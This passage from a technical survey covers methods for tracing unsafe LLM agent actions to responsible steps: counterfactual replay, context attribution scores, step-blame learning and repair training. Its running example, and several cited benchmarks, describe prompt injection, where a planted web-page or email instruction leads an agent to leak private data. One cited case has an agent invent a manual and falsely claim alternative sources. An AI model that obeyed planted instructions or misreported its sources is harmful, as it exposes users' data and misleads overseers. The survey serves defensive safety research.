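- *Validated* branches rely on a program that can establish the effect from the policy or the state, without a complete re-run.
- *Estimated* branches contain an inferred outcome.

This distinction is useful, but *BLINDSPOT* gives no counts or results for any of the three. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of its branches are real replays, or whether the estimated outcomes match what happens when the agent runs.

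Even a validated branch can make an intervention look more effective than it is. A program can confirm that blocking a file transfer prevents that transfer, but the user may ask again two turns later. In *BLINDSPOT*'s ordinary tests, GPT-4o eventually complied after 27% of its initial refusals, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only letting the run continue would show whether the intervention prevented the harm or just delayed it.

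### How many model calls replay takes

Replaying every step of a run of $n$ steps takes about $Kn(n+1)/2$ model calls, if the new runs are as long as the original. A run of 24 steps, the average in *HINTBench*, needs 6,000 calls with $K = 20$ and 600,000 with $K = 2{,}000$. A run of 100 steps needs 101,000 calls even with $K = 20$.

Shapley values take more computation. With 50 random orders and 20 rollouts for each combination, a 24-step run needs 25,000 new runs. On average, the agent chooses again at half the steps, so this takes about 300,000 model calls. *Causal Agent Replay* computes these values only when a developer asks for them, and stops when it reaches a set budget.

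Reading the record first can reduce the number of calls. If it narrows the search to three steps around the middle of a 24-step run, testing them with 20 rollouts each takes about 720 calls. However, the tests will miss the responsible step if it isn't among the three.

Short runs make large-scale testing practical. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most four searches per question. Across 1,000 questions, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and re-ran the agent from that point, which gave 23,322 observations. They reused the recorded steps before each deletion, so they had to run only the steps after it.

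Combining many runs also saves compute. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to invite job applicants to an interview. They generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of a résumé, but resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified, for example, made rejection much more likely. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. A developer can use these averages to learn which kinds of choice usually matter, but not to establish what caused a particular incident.

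### Restoring the situation

Replay assumes the agent can return to the same situation. The agent's context is easy to restore from a complete log, but its behaviour is harder to reproduce, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next token. Hosted services process requests in batches, and small rounding differences between batches can change a token. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used temperature 0 and identical hardware, but acknowledge that this does not make a model perfectly deterministic.

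*Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the replayed action matches the recorded one. If the match rate is 95% per step and mismatches are independent, an unchanged run of 20 steps would repeat in full only 36% of the time. In the paper's tests, a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated exactly.

Re-running a trajectory may not reproduce it exactly. This is a serious problem for a test that compares two single runs, since they might have differed even if the action hadn't been changed. Comparing violation rates over many runs with the changed action and many with the original reduces the problem, because the same randomness affects both groups. The runs with the original action should be new, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one recorded outcome.

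The environment is often harder to restore than the model. A simulator can save and reload its state. *BLINDSPOT* records a fingerprint of the state before and after every step, so a program can confirm that a replay followed the recorded path. A real email account has no similar features, and replaying the email run 20 times with working tools could leak the customer file each time.

*Causal Agent Replay* leaves real tools with side effects out of its scope and uses mock tools that return reproducible results. But a recording contains responses only to the actions the agent took. If the support agent looks up a different order during the replay, someone must have prepared a response, or a simulator must generate one. An unrealistic response may change what the agent does next, which makes the estimated effect less reliable.

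Mock tools also leave out variation in the environment. If the web page in the email run always returns the planted instruction, the attack occurs in every replay instead of in one run out of six. The replays can still measure how the assistant responds to the attack, but not how much the altered page added to the risk.

On live websites, a changed run can quickly diverge from the original. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that sometimes tries to use page elements that don't exist. To get pairs of runs that differed in one respect, they removed the valid action the agent had chosen at its first step and ran the agent again. The agent invented an element in only 38% of these cases. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in just 28.1% of pairs. The pages it had reached in the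 two runs had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means the pages contain the same words.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that researchers can't meaningfully swap the model's internal states between the two runs after they diverge. Researchers can still compare violation rates, because that only requires the runs to start from the same situation and face the same safety check at the end. But the comparison can't show how the change affected a particular later step, because step 7 of the original run, for example, may have no counterpart in the changed one. The study also reports no unchanged re-run, so some of the divergence may have come from the websites or the model's own variation rather than the missing action.

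## Tracing an unsafe action to what the agent had read and written

Replaying a run requires restoring the environment and letting the agent act again. An easier test needs no tools or new actions. It keeps the recorded action and changes only the text in the model's context. Because language models assign a probability to any continuation of their context, a developer can calculate how likely the recorded action would have been if the agent had never read a certain web page.

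This method works backward from the unsafe action to find which earlier part of the context made it likely. That part may be an instruction, a tool result, a stored memory or something the agent wrote itself.

### Two ways to score the context

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the components of the context in the order they arrived, usually one message, thought or tool result each, and let $y$ be the unsafe action. *Incremental attribution* adds the components one at a time and records how much each one changes the log-probability of the action:

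$$g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

*Leave-one-out attribution* starts from the full context and removes one component:

$$\ell_i = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, c_{i+1}, \dots, c_n)$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the component doubles the probability of the action, and a score of 2.3 means it makes the action ten times as likely. The incremental scores add up to the total change between the first component and the full context, but leave-one-out scores generally don't. Researchers often divide scores by the number of tokens in the action so that long and short actions are comparable.

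Both methods take about one model evaluation per component, far fewer than replay needs.

### Two components with the same instruction

Suppose the email assistant opens two web pages that each contain the planted instruction to include customer data, and then attaches the customer file. The probabilities below are invented. With only the system instructions in its context, the assistant would attach the file with probability 0.001.

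| Component | Probability after adding it | Incremental score | Probability without it | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| First web page | 0.80 | 4.38 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Second web page | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Leaving out either page alone changes little because the other still contains the instruction. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the user's harmless request first. Removing both pages would lower the probability to 0.01, a change of 4.50. Incremental attribution finds this influence but assigns nearly all of it to whichever page came first. If a developer blocked only that page, the assistant would still attach the file 80% of the time. Shapley values would give each page 2.25.

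*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in question answering, in which one text contains an instruction to answer with a certain release date and another is an honest announcement of the same date. Shapley values handle such cases, and *TracLLM* reduces the computation they need in long contexts by scoring groups of texts, keeping the highest-scoring groups and splitting only those.

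When an instruction appears twice in an agent run, the second copy is often in the agent's own text. After reading the altered page, the email assistant writes a plan that repeats the instruction, and the plan can continue the attack even without the page. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) saw a small effect of this kind while testing a defence that removes planted instructions from tool results. Attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time when the agent's earlier reasoning stayed in the context, and 0.29% when a placeholder replaced it.

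### From components to sentences

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply attribution in two stages. They first compute incremental scores for the whole trajectory and select the components with the largest increases. They then search each selected component for the sentences responsible.

Let $C$ be the context up to and including the selected component, and $s$ one of its sentences. The second stage adds two quantities:

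$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid C) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid C)$$

Drop is high if the action becomes less likely without the sentence. Hold is high if the sentence alone makes the action likely. When they are added, the term for the full context cancels:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) + \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid C \setminus s)$$

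The combined score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except it. This partly solves the duplicate problem, because two sentences with the same instruction would both have a low Drop but a high Hold.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same model to compute the scores. They designed seven of the cases themselves and took the eighth, a web search, from an existing benchmark. Four of the runs show acceptable behaviour, and the rest show a fault.

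| What the agent did | Component with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
| Moved a delivery to the garage because of heavy rain | The agent's memory retrieval, with the updated weather and risk level |
| Recommended gentle exercise to a user with a knee injury | The agent's own earlier reply about the injury |
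| Sent private address data to an outsider | An email containing a planted instruction |
| Answered questions about a document correctly | The user's questions |
| Gave "Belarus" as the answer to a search task, which was wrong | The first page of search results |
| Invented a training manual after failing to find the source report | The user's description of the report |
| Calculated a total cost correctly | The contents of the procurement file |

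In the training manual case, attribution added information that the log alone didn't give. The agent claimed to have used "alternative sources", but the scores pointed to the user's own prompt. In the Belarus case, some sentences in which the agent admitted that it hadn't found the answer also scored fairly high. Those sentences are very unlikely to have been reasons to answer "Belarus", so a high score doesn't always identify a reason for the action.

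Only the sentence stage has a numerical evaluation. Five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept those that all five had marked. The combined score ranked one of these sentences first 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. Both figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test probably covered 16 components, which would make the difference two components. The only evidence for the first stage, which has to find the right component in the whole run, is the case descriptions.

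*AgentDoG* (2026), a system for detecting and classifying unsafe trajectories, adopts the same two-stage method to explain them.

### A larger test

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) test the component stage on a much larger scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Their benchmark contains 1,351 runs from AgentDojo, which exposes tool-using agents to planted instructions, and from two parts of Agent3Sigma, a set of security tests. The two parts are Stage, which has multi-turn conversations, and Canary, in which agents work with real tools. The behaviour to explain is an unsafe action in 532 runs, a refusal in 410 and an ordinary action that serves the user's task in 409.

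Each run has one *primary component*, labelled as the root cause. About 24% of the unsafe runs also have an *attack chain*, which traces how the manipulation developed, and about 40% have an *execution chain*, which lists the components through which the agent carried out the harm. In one example, a user builds up a pretext over several messages (the attack chain), then gives the instruction that counts as the primary component. The tool calls the agent makes to reach the credentials form the execution chain.

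The next table shows how often each method ranked the primary component first in the 1,349 runs with results.

| Behaviour | Method | Primary component immediately before the action | Further back | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | Incremental | 100% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| | Leave-one-out | 100% | 12.0% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | Incremental | 41.3% | 30.1% | 34.1% |
| | Leave-one-out | 85.2% | 36.8% | 54.1% |
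| Refusal | Incremental | 18.0% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| | Leave-one-out | 94.6% | 44.6% | 69.7% |

The perfect scores mean little, because in those runs the only candidates were the system instructions and the user's request. In the other runs, both methods did worse when other components separated the cause from the action. Chen and colleagues describe ordinary actions as the easiest to attribute with both methods, but their results show the opposite for leave-one-out. Duplication may explain this, because the primary component of an ordinary action is typically the user's request, and later plans and tool results repeat much of it, so removing the request changes little.

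Incremental attribution identified the primary component 36.9% of the time, slightly less often than a program would if it always named the component immediately before the action. That program would be right in 511 of the 1,349 runs, or 37.9%. Leave-one-out was right 53.7% of the time, but only 32.5% of the time on unsafe actions in Canary, the part with real tools.

Leave-one-out was also much better at finding how an agent carried out the harm than how the manipulation developed. Its three highest-ranked components included 64–90% of the execution chain on average, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21–29% of the attack chain. This is a serious weakness for an investigator who wants to know how an attacker gained influence over several turns.

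The labels are hard to assess. Chen and colleagues state that people reviewed them, but the validation they describe consists of automatic consistency checks and review by a language model, and they report no figures for human agreement.

### An influence is not a decision

In the original email run, with one altered page, that page would probably be the strongest influence on the bad plan. The plan is still the step to correct, because the assistant could have ignored the page's instruction. Suppose the page raises the probability of a bad plan, counting all wordings together, from 0.001 to 0.35. The page's score is then $\ln 350 \approx 5.9$, but the assistant still makes a safe plan 65% of the time with the same page in its context. A developer who looks only at the score might filter web pages and leave the assistant just as likely to obey the next planted instruction.

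The method ranks only what came before the action it is explaining, so it can't select that action itself. A developer who starts from the plan won't find the plan in the ranking. If the developer starts from the attachment at step 4 instead, the plan is a candidate but is ranked against the page it repeats. One could trace the attachment back to the plan, then resample the agent's choice at that step to see whether a different plan would have prevented the leak.

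A component can also score highly for supplying a harmless detail. The assistant has to write the customer file's name to attach it, and it got that name from the file listing at step 1. Without the listing, the exact recorded action would be very unlikely, so the listing may score as highly as the planted instruction.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Influence Is Not Authority* with 24 sets of cases. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the transfer is identical whether the account number comes from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. They used leave-one-out to compute a score that compares the user's influence with that of untrusted text. A lower score looks more like an attack.

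Moving the value from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with one scoring model and 1.01 with another. When the value came from the tool, changing the action to an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to Mallory, lowered the average score by a further 0.53 and 0.46 respectively. On average, the score therefore fell more after a harmless change in where the agent found the value than after a change to an unauthorised action. The cases are small and artificial, which made it possible to change one thing at a time.

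*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against planted instructions, tries to build the distinction into its definition. An action counts as driven by tool results only if those results influence it beyond what the user's task warrants. This definition seems right, but deciding what the task warrants requires a judgement about permission, which can't be made from the probabilities alone.

Omissions cause a different difficulty, because the context may lack a reminder the agent needed. When the cleaning agent declares its task done with the tap still running, the declaration can serve as the target action, but a missing reminder can't be removed to test its effect. A developer would have to add one to the context and see whether the declaration became less likely.

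### One cause for each run

Chen and colleagues labelled exactly one primary component in every run. They argue that an unordered list of causes would not separate the component that most directly determines the behaviour from those that pass information along, and that annotators would find it harder to agree. A single label also makes scoring simple. But annotators must then choose between, for example, the page that contained an instruction and the agent's plan to follow it, and a method that ranks the unlabelled one first is marked wrong.

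*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that the source of an agent's action depends on what is being asked about it. When an airline agent cancels a reservation, the company's policy explains why it was allowed to cancel, and the user's message supplied the reservation number. The paper's benchmark has 1,396 questions about where a policy, a value, a failure or an unsafe behaviour came from, each with a labelled source.

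The method compares the recorded action with an alternative that lacks the feature in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. It then uses gradients to measure how sensitive the model's preference between the two is to each part of the context, and gives extra weight to text that resembles the question.

One test changed only the question and kept the run and the action the same. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct source, so a source in first place scores 1 and one in second place scores 0.5. The method scored 0.67 on the original questions. When the question was about a different aspect of the action, the method's score for finding the original source fell to 0.36, but it scored 0.70 for finding the new question's source. The same action therefore had different correct sources for the two questions, and the method usually ranked the relevant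 one near the top.

Labels can be ambiguous even when they are based on a specific question. At least one reviewer flagged 246 of the 1,396 labels (17.6%), and Liu and colleagues found that every flag reflected a plausible alternative source. Labels that assign one cause to an action without specifying a question are probably more ambiguous.

### Without access to the agent's probabilities

Both basic scores require the probability that the model assigns to an action it has already taken, given contexts it never saw. Kim and colleagues note that commercial services typically don't provide this probability, so they use a smaller open model as a stand-in. They cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores from models that differed tenfold in size had a correlation of 0.94. In their own tests, a defence using stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters protected an agent running on Gemini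 3 Pro nearly perfectly.

This is good evidence that a stand-in can find planted instructions, but the stand-in may still misjudge a particular incident because models differ in which instructions they obey. If the stand-in would have ignored the page that misled the assistant, removing that page changes the stand-in's probabilities less than it would have changed the assistant's.

A language model can instead be asked to read the record, which may be enough for planted instructions. On the questions about unsafe behaviour, all from AgentDojo runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the labelled source 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% for a system that Liu and colleagues built from small open models. On questions about how an earlier failure spread, the figures were 22.2% for Sonnet and 41.6% for their system.

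Another of their results raises doubts about what such labels measure. Liu and colleagues scored runs by Qwen3.5-9B with that model and several others. One of these, a Granite model with 2 billion parameters, was much worse than Qwen at reproducing the agent's actions but better at ranking the labelled sources. They take this as support for using other models in place of the agent's own. But if the labels recorded what had influenced the agent, one would expect the agent's own probabilities to have an advantage. The labels may instead mark text that is visibly connected to the action. Liu and colleagues define their task in roughly these terms, as tracing an action's basis in the visible history, and distinguish it from finding causes inside the model.

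## Learning step-level blame from whole-run labels

Marking by hand which step in a log made the run unsafe is slow. Labeling the whole run as safe or unsafe takes much less work, and in a simulator a program can do it automatically. With enough of these labels, a model can learn which steps tend to make runs unsafe, even if nobody has marked any steps.

One unsafe run isn't enough to show which step was to blame, because all its steps share the same label. Finding that step requires comparing runs that have some steps in common but end differently. Suppose thousands of noodle-cooking runs include filling a pot, and some of them also include lighting the burner beside the oil. Many of the runs that include filling the pot are safe, so that step can't make a run unsafe by itself. Lighting the burner beside the oil is the more likely cause, because it occurs only in unsafe runs.

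Giving each step the label of its run works poorly. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch for task success in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Early in training, about 22% of the steps in failed runs brought the agent closer to its goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not.

### Estimating the chance of disaster from a state

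An older approach in reinforcement learning is to estimate how likely a bad ending is from each state. The textbook method, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimate for each state a little towards the estimate for the next one:

$$\hat q(s_t) \leftarrow \hat q(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\hat q(s_{t+1}) - \hat q(s_t)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. At the end of a run, the verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) replaces the next estimate. Over many runs, the verdicts spread backward from the last states to earlier ones, and a state that occurs in several runs gets an average of their outcomes. If the runs come from the agent's current policy, the learned values estimate the probability of a violation, and their changes along a run show where the risk rose.

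*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi et al., 2021) studies *dead-end* states, from which a bad outcome can no longer be avoided. This is a stricter condition than a violation probability of 1, which depends on what the agent would do. The assistant that obeys every web page is certain to leak the customer file once the altered page loads, but it doesn't reach a dead end until it sends the file, because before then a more careful assistant could still ignore the instruction. The step that enters a dead end is therefore close to the last preventable step.

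Dead ends are hard to learn from recorded runs because the records cover only the actions that somebody tried. A state may look like a dead end just because no recorded run took the way out.

Cheng and colleagues use a related idea to train language-model agents. They merge identical states from all runs of a task into one graph, in which each action leads from one state to another. They then compute $d(s)$, the lowest total cost of any observed path from state $s$ to success. An action $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$ gets the reward

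$$R(s,a,s') = r\,\omega^{\,d(s') + c(s,a)},$$

where $r$ is the reward for success, $c$ is the cost of the action and $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1. The method compares this reward with those of other actions taken from the same state. If no observed path leads from $s'$ to success, $d(s')$ is set just above the largest finite distance in the graph, so the action gets a low reward. This can single out the step where a failed run went wrong and spare the useful steps before it.

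The ALFWorld measurements used only eight runs per task, so some of these apparent dead ends were probably bad luck. The method also needs several runs to pass through exactly the same state, which is common in a household simulator but rare in long email conversations. Cheng and colleagues tested it on task success. A safety version would have to count only safe completions as successes and include in each state any history that the safety condition depends on. Otherwise, a plate that was clean before the agent put the apple on it would look the same as one that the agent wiped afterwards.

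### TraCeS

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) applies the idea directly to safety. It learns from labels that only mark behaviour as accepted or rejected, without being given the safety rule or how much unsafe behaviour the rule allows.

The input is a sequence of states and actions from a simulated robot. A small recurrent network reads them one step at a time and keeps a short numerical summary of everything so far. By comparing the summary before and after step $t$, it produces a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the run contains no violation is the product of these factors:

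$$\hat p = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_t$$

A factor of 1 means the step adds no sign of a violation, and a factor of 0.1 divides the predicted probability that the run is safe by ten. The blame for each step is $-\log f_t$, and these values add up over the run. For example, the factors 1, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95 give a prediction of 0.093, and nearly all the blame falls on the third step.

The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss

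$$\mathcal{L} = -\psi \log \hat p - (1-\psi)\log(1-\hat p),$$

where $\psi$ is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. A safe run pushes every factor towards 1. An unsafe run pushes only the product down, without indicating which factor should fall. Steps that are common in safe runs therefore stay near 1, and the blame falls on the steps that safe runs lack.

The factors describe whether a violation has already happened, not the chance that one will happen later. They can't exceed 1 because the method assumes that later actions can't undo a violation. In the email run, TraCeS should ideally assign the blame to step 5, when the agent sent the file, even though the violation probability rose most at step 3. It is therefore better suited to finding the boundary step than the decision that led to it.

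Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 control tasks with runs of 100 to 1,000 steps. In four of them, a robot has to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. In the other eight, a robot has to circle an area or run down an avenue without crossing the boundaries. A run becomes unsafe when more than 25 of its steps break the rule. The network never receives the step-by-step record of violations or the limit of 25. Low and colleagues use the blame values as penalties when they train the robot's policy.

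The main experiments used many labels per run, rather than one. Each label covered the run from its start to the current step, with a new label every 20 steps in eight tasks and every 5 steps in the other four. A 1,000-step run labelled every 20 steps therefore had 50 labels. If the label is "safe" at step 20 and "unsafe" at step 40, the violation must lie between steps 21 and 40.

With these labels, TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler method that also had to learn both the costs and the limit did so on five. A standard method that was given the true costs earned more reward than TraCeS on 11 tasks but exceeded the limit on five. These averages don't show how many individual runs were unsafe. On one task, TraCeS averaged 24.7, so many of its runs may have exceeded the limit.

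Low and colleagues also tried a single label at the end of each run on four of the tasks, with 5,000 labelled runs for each:

| Task | Average cost with labels during the run | Average cost with one label at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 6.2 |

The policies trained on a single label exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks and earned less reward on all four. The comparison isn't exact because the number of labelled runs differed, but it suggests that training on whole-run labels alone works much less well.

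Low and colleagues checked the blame values against known unsafe steps, using the simulator's true costs. Steps with no true cost received less blame than average, and blame was concentrated around the step where the total cost crossed the limit of 25. This is good evidence that the values contain information about timing. But the checks average over groups of steps, so they don't show how often the step with the most blame is the one that crossed the limit. The crossing is also an odd target, because each of the 25 costly steps before it added just as much to the total. The tasks involve no language models, so the results may not apply to agents that use tools.

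### When a harmless action gets the blame

The main danger in learning from verdicts is that a harmless action may occur mostly in unsafe runs. Suppose the email assistant compresses its attachments whenever there are several of them, which usually happens when it has added the customer file. The following counts are invented:

| Customer file attached | Attachments compressed | Runs | Unsafe runs |
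|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45 | 45 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| No | No | 145 | 0 |

Every run with the customer file was unsafe, whether or not the assistant compressed anything, and no run without the file was unsafe. Someone who compared runs only by whether they included compression would blame compression, because 45 of the 50 runs with it were unsafe (90%), compared with 5 of the 150 runs without it (3%).

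A model like TraCeS can separate the two actions because of the ten runs in the middle rows. In the other runs, the assistant compressed its attachments exactly when it attached the customer file. If the model were trained only on those runs, blaming compression would give the same loss as blaming the attachment. If the model then blamed compression, an agent trained on its output might stop compressing files but keep leaking the customer file.

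The five safe runs with compression are the most useful because they show that compression is harmless, which leaves the attachment as the only explanation for the unsafe runs. The five unsafe runs without compression show that attaching the file is harmful, but they don't rule out that compression is harmful too. To rule out a suspected action, a developer should therefore look for safe runs that contain it.

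Labels during the run also help. If the run is still safe just after the assistant compresses the files, compression did not break the rule. Low and colleagues note that having fewer such labels makes it harder to distinguish behaviour that indicates violations from behaviour that merely accompanies them. When they labelled every 100 steps instead of every 20, with 1,000 labelled runs, the average cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0 on Walker2d but fell slightly on Ant, so the effect depends on the task.

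More recorded runs don't help if the real cause is missing from the record. Zhang constructs a case in which even the direction of an action's effect is unknowable. A version with the email assistant might involve a hidden mail setting that is on in half the runs. The assistant compresses its attachments exactly when the setting is on, and every run is safe. Perhaps compression prevented a leak whenever the setting was on, or perhaps it would have caused one whenever the setting was off. Both explanations fit these records and would fit any further records from this assistant.

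Counterfactual replay can determine whether compression affects the outcome if a developer forces compression in some new runs and prevents it in others. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under certain conditions. Both groups must start from the same state, including any part of it that the text doesn't record, and use the same later policy, safety check and sources of randomness. Training on a safe and an unsafe action from the same context relies on a similar comparison.

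### Finding the decisive step in failed runs

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SOAP, a method that looks for the decisive error without training on labelled steps. It starts from a collection of failed runs. Most steps in these runs are still ordinary, so SOAP learns what ordinary steps look like and searches for steps that differ.

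An unmodified language model reads each step, and SOAP averages its hidden states into a vector $v_t$. It stacks the vectors from the collection into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they lie. From the first 20 directions, it selects a consecutive group. It measures how far $v_t$ extends along each direction in the group, squares these lengths and takes their average, $q_t$. The step's score is

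$$S_t = \frac{1}{q_t + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the usual directions poorly gets a high score.

Later steps often score highest because they show the consequences of an earlier mistake. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention to estimate how much each later step $t$ depends on an earlier step $i$. With these weights $w_{i,t}$, it passes part of the later scores back:

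$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

SOAP selects the step with the highest $\tilde S_i$. In the film example, suppose the misread ranking scores 0.8 and the wrong final count scores 1.0. If the final count is the only later step that depends on the ranking and $\gamma = 0.6$, the ranking's score rises to 1.4. The final count has no steps after it, so its score stays at 1.0 and SOAP selects the ranking.

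For each dataset, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used 30% of the runs as the collection, 20% to choose settings and 50% for testing. The table gives step accuracy when the methods had no access to the correct answer. The middle column shows the best result from eight other methods using the same model.

| Dataset | Runs | Best other method, Qwen3.5-9B | SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | SOAP, DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
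| Who&When, short logs | 126 | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.5% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One logs | 58 | 21.8% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| CORRECT-Error | 2,226 | 59.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 85 | 23.3% | 35.7% | 42.6% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 20.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |

On the short Who&When logs, passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% with Qwen3.5-9B, but on the Magentic-One logs it added only about one percentage point. On the last dataset, SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than a prompting method with GPT-4o, which reached 28.3%.

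The method still needs some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used them to choose its settings. For the Magentic-One logs, they had about 12 labelled runs with which to choose among 210 possible groups of directions for each layer of the model. Settings chosen from so few runs may not be reliable on new data.

Failure labels also seem to add little to SOAP's accuracy. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the collection with a mix of newly generated successful and failed runs, accuracy on the short logs was 46.6%, almost as high as before. The method therefore works more like a detector of unusual steps than a way of learning from run labels which steps to blame. It could miss habitual mistakes as a result. If an agent leaves the burner on in most of its runs, for example, that step may no longer count as unusual.

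### Comparing a trained model with its reference

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, June 2026) collects no verdicts for this purpose. Its method, *Progress Advantage*, assigns blame to steps based on which actions reinforcement learning has already made more or less likely.

Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

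$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A^*(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage, roughly how much better action $a$ is than the usual action in state $s$. Rearranging gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

A developer can calculate this ratio for every token and combine the values into a score for each step. The step with the lowest score is the predicted mistake. For example, if the trained model gives an action a probability of 0.02 and the reference gives it 0.08, the log ratio is −1.39. If the trained model gives it 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.10, the log ratio is 1.10.

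Oh and colleagues tested this method on Who&When. On the Magentic-One logs, the method's step accuracy was close to that of AgenTracer, which was trained on step labels and scored 20.7% on those logs in its own paper. They also used the scores to predict whether whole customer-service runs would succeed. The AUROC, which is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one (0.5 is guessing), ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge did better than the method for three of the four agents.

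The formula is exact only if training reached the best possible policy and the developer has the right reference model. Companies rarely publish the intermediate versions of their models, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the original base model as the reference. To test the effect of this substitution, they trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model made 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles, and the method picked one attempt per puzzle. It picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but did only 4.1 percentage points better than a random choice with the base model.

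SOAP and Progress Advantage were both tested on task failure, and neither has been shown to find the step responsible for a safety violation. Progress Advantage's results would depend on what the model's training rewarded. If training rewarded finishing tasks quickly and never penalised skipped safety checks, going straight to the stove without moving the oil bottle could get a high score, and the method would then attribute the violation to some other step.

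## Rolling back an unsafe run and training on the repaired step

A developer who has located the responsible step can use it to teach the agent a better choice. *SafeBranch*, which Lee and colleagues developed for household robots in *IS-Bench*, returns an unsafe run to that step and gets a safer action from the same agent. It then trains the agent to prefer the safer action to the original one. The two actions are called a *branch pair* because they start from the same context and lead the run in different directions. After training, the agent works without a second model checking its actions.

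### From an unsafe run to a training pair

The fan-cleaning run described earlier produces two branch pairs, one for the attempt to wipe the running fan with a wet towel and one for the tap left on at the end.

A program checks the safety conditions before each action and again after the agent completes the task. For example, it stops the agent from wiping while the fan is on, and at the end it detects that the tap is still on.

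In the fan example, the step to repair is the wipe that the program has just stopped. When a violation shows only at the end of the run, a *critic*, GPT-4o, has to find the step from the final image and the list of actions. It decides whether a final action is missing, an object is in the wrong place, or the agent chose a wrong action earlier, and uses that to pick the step. In the tap example, it picks the point just before the agent declares the task done.

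The system then restores the simulator and the agent's context to that point. The agent would probably make the same choice again, so the critic writes a hint. For the fan, the hint is "Turn the fan off before wiping it with a wet towel." The agent reads this along with its usual input and proposes to turn off the fan. It writes the action and a sentence of reasoning itself, although such a specific hint leaves it little to work out.

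Before training, the system deletes the hint from the recorded input, so both actions in the pair have the same context. When Lee and colleagues left the hints in the training data and tested the agent without them, it completed 13.8% of tasks safely instead of 28.1%. In one test, the agent justified turning off the fan by citing guidance that was no longer in its input.

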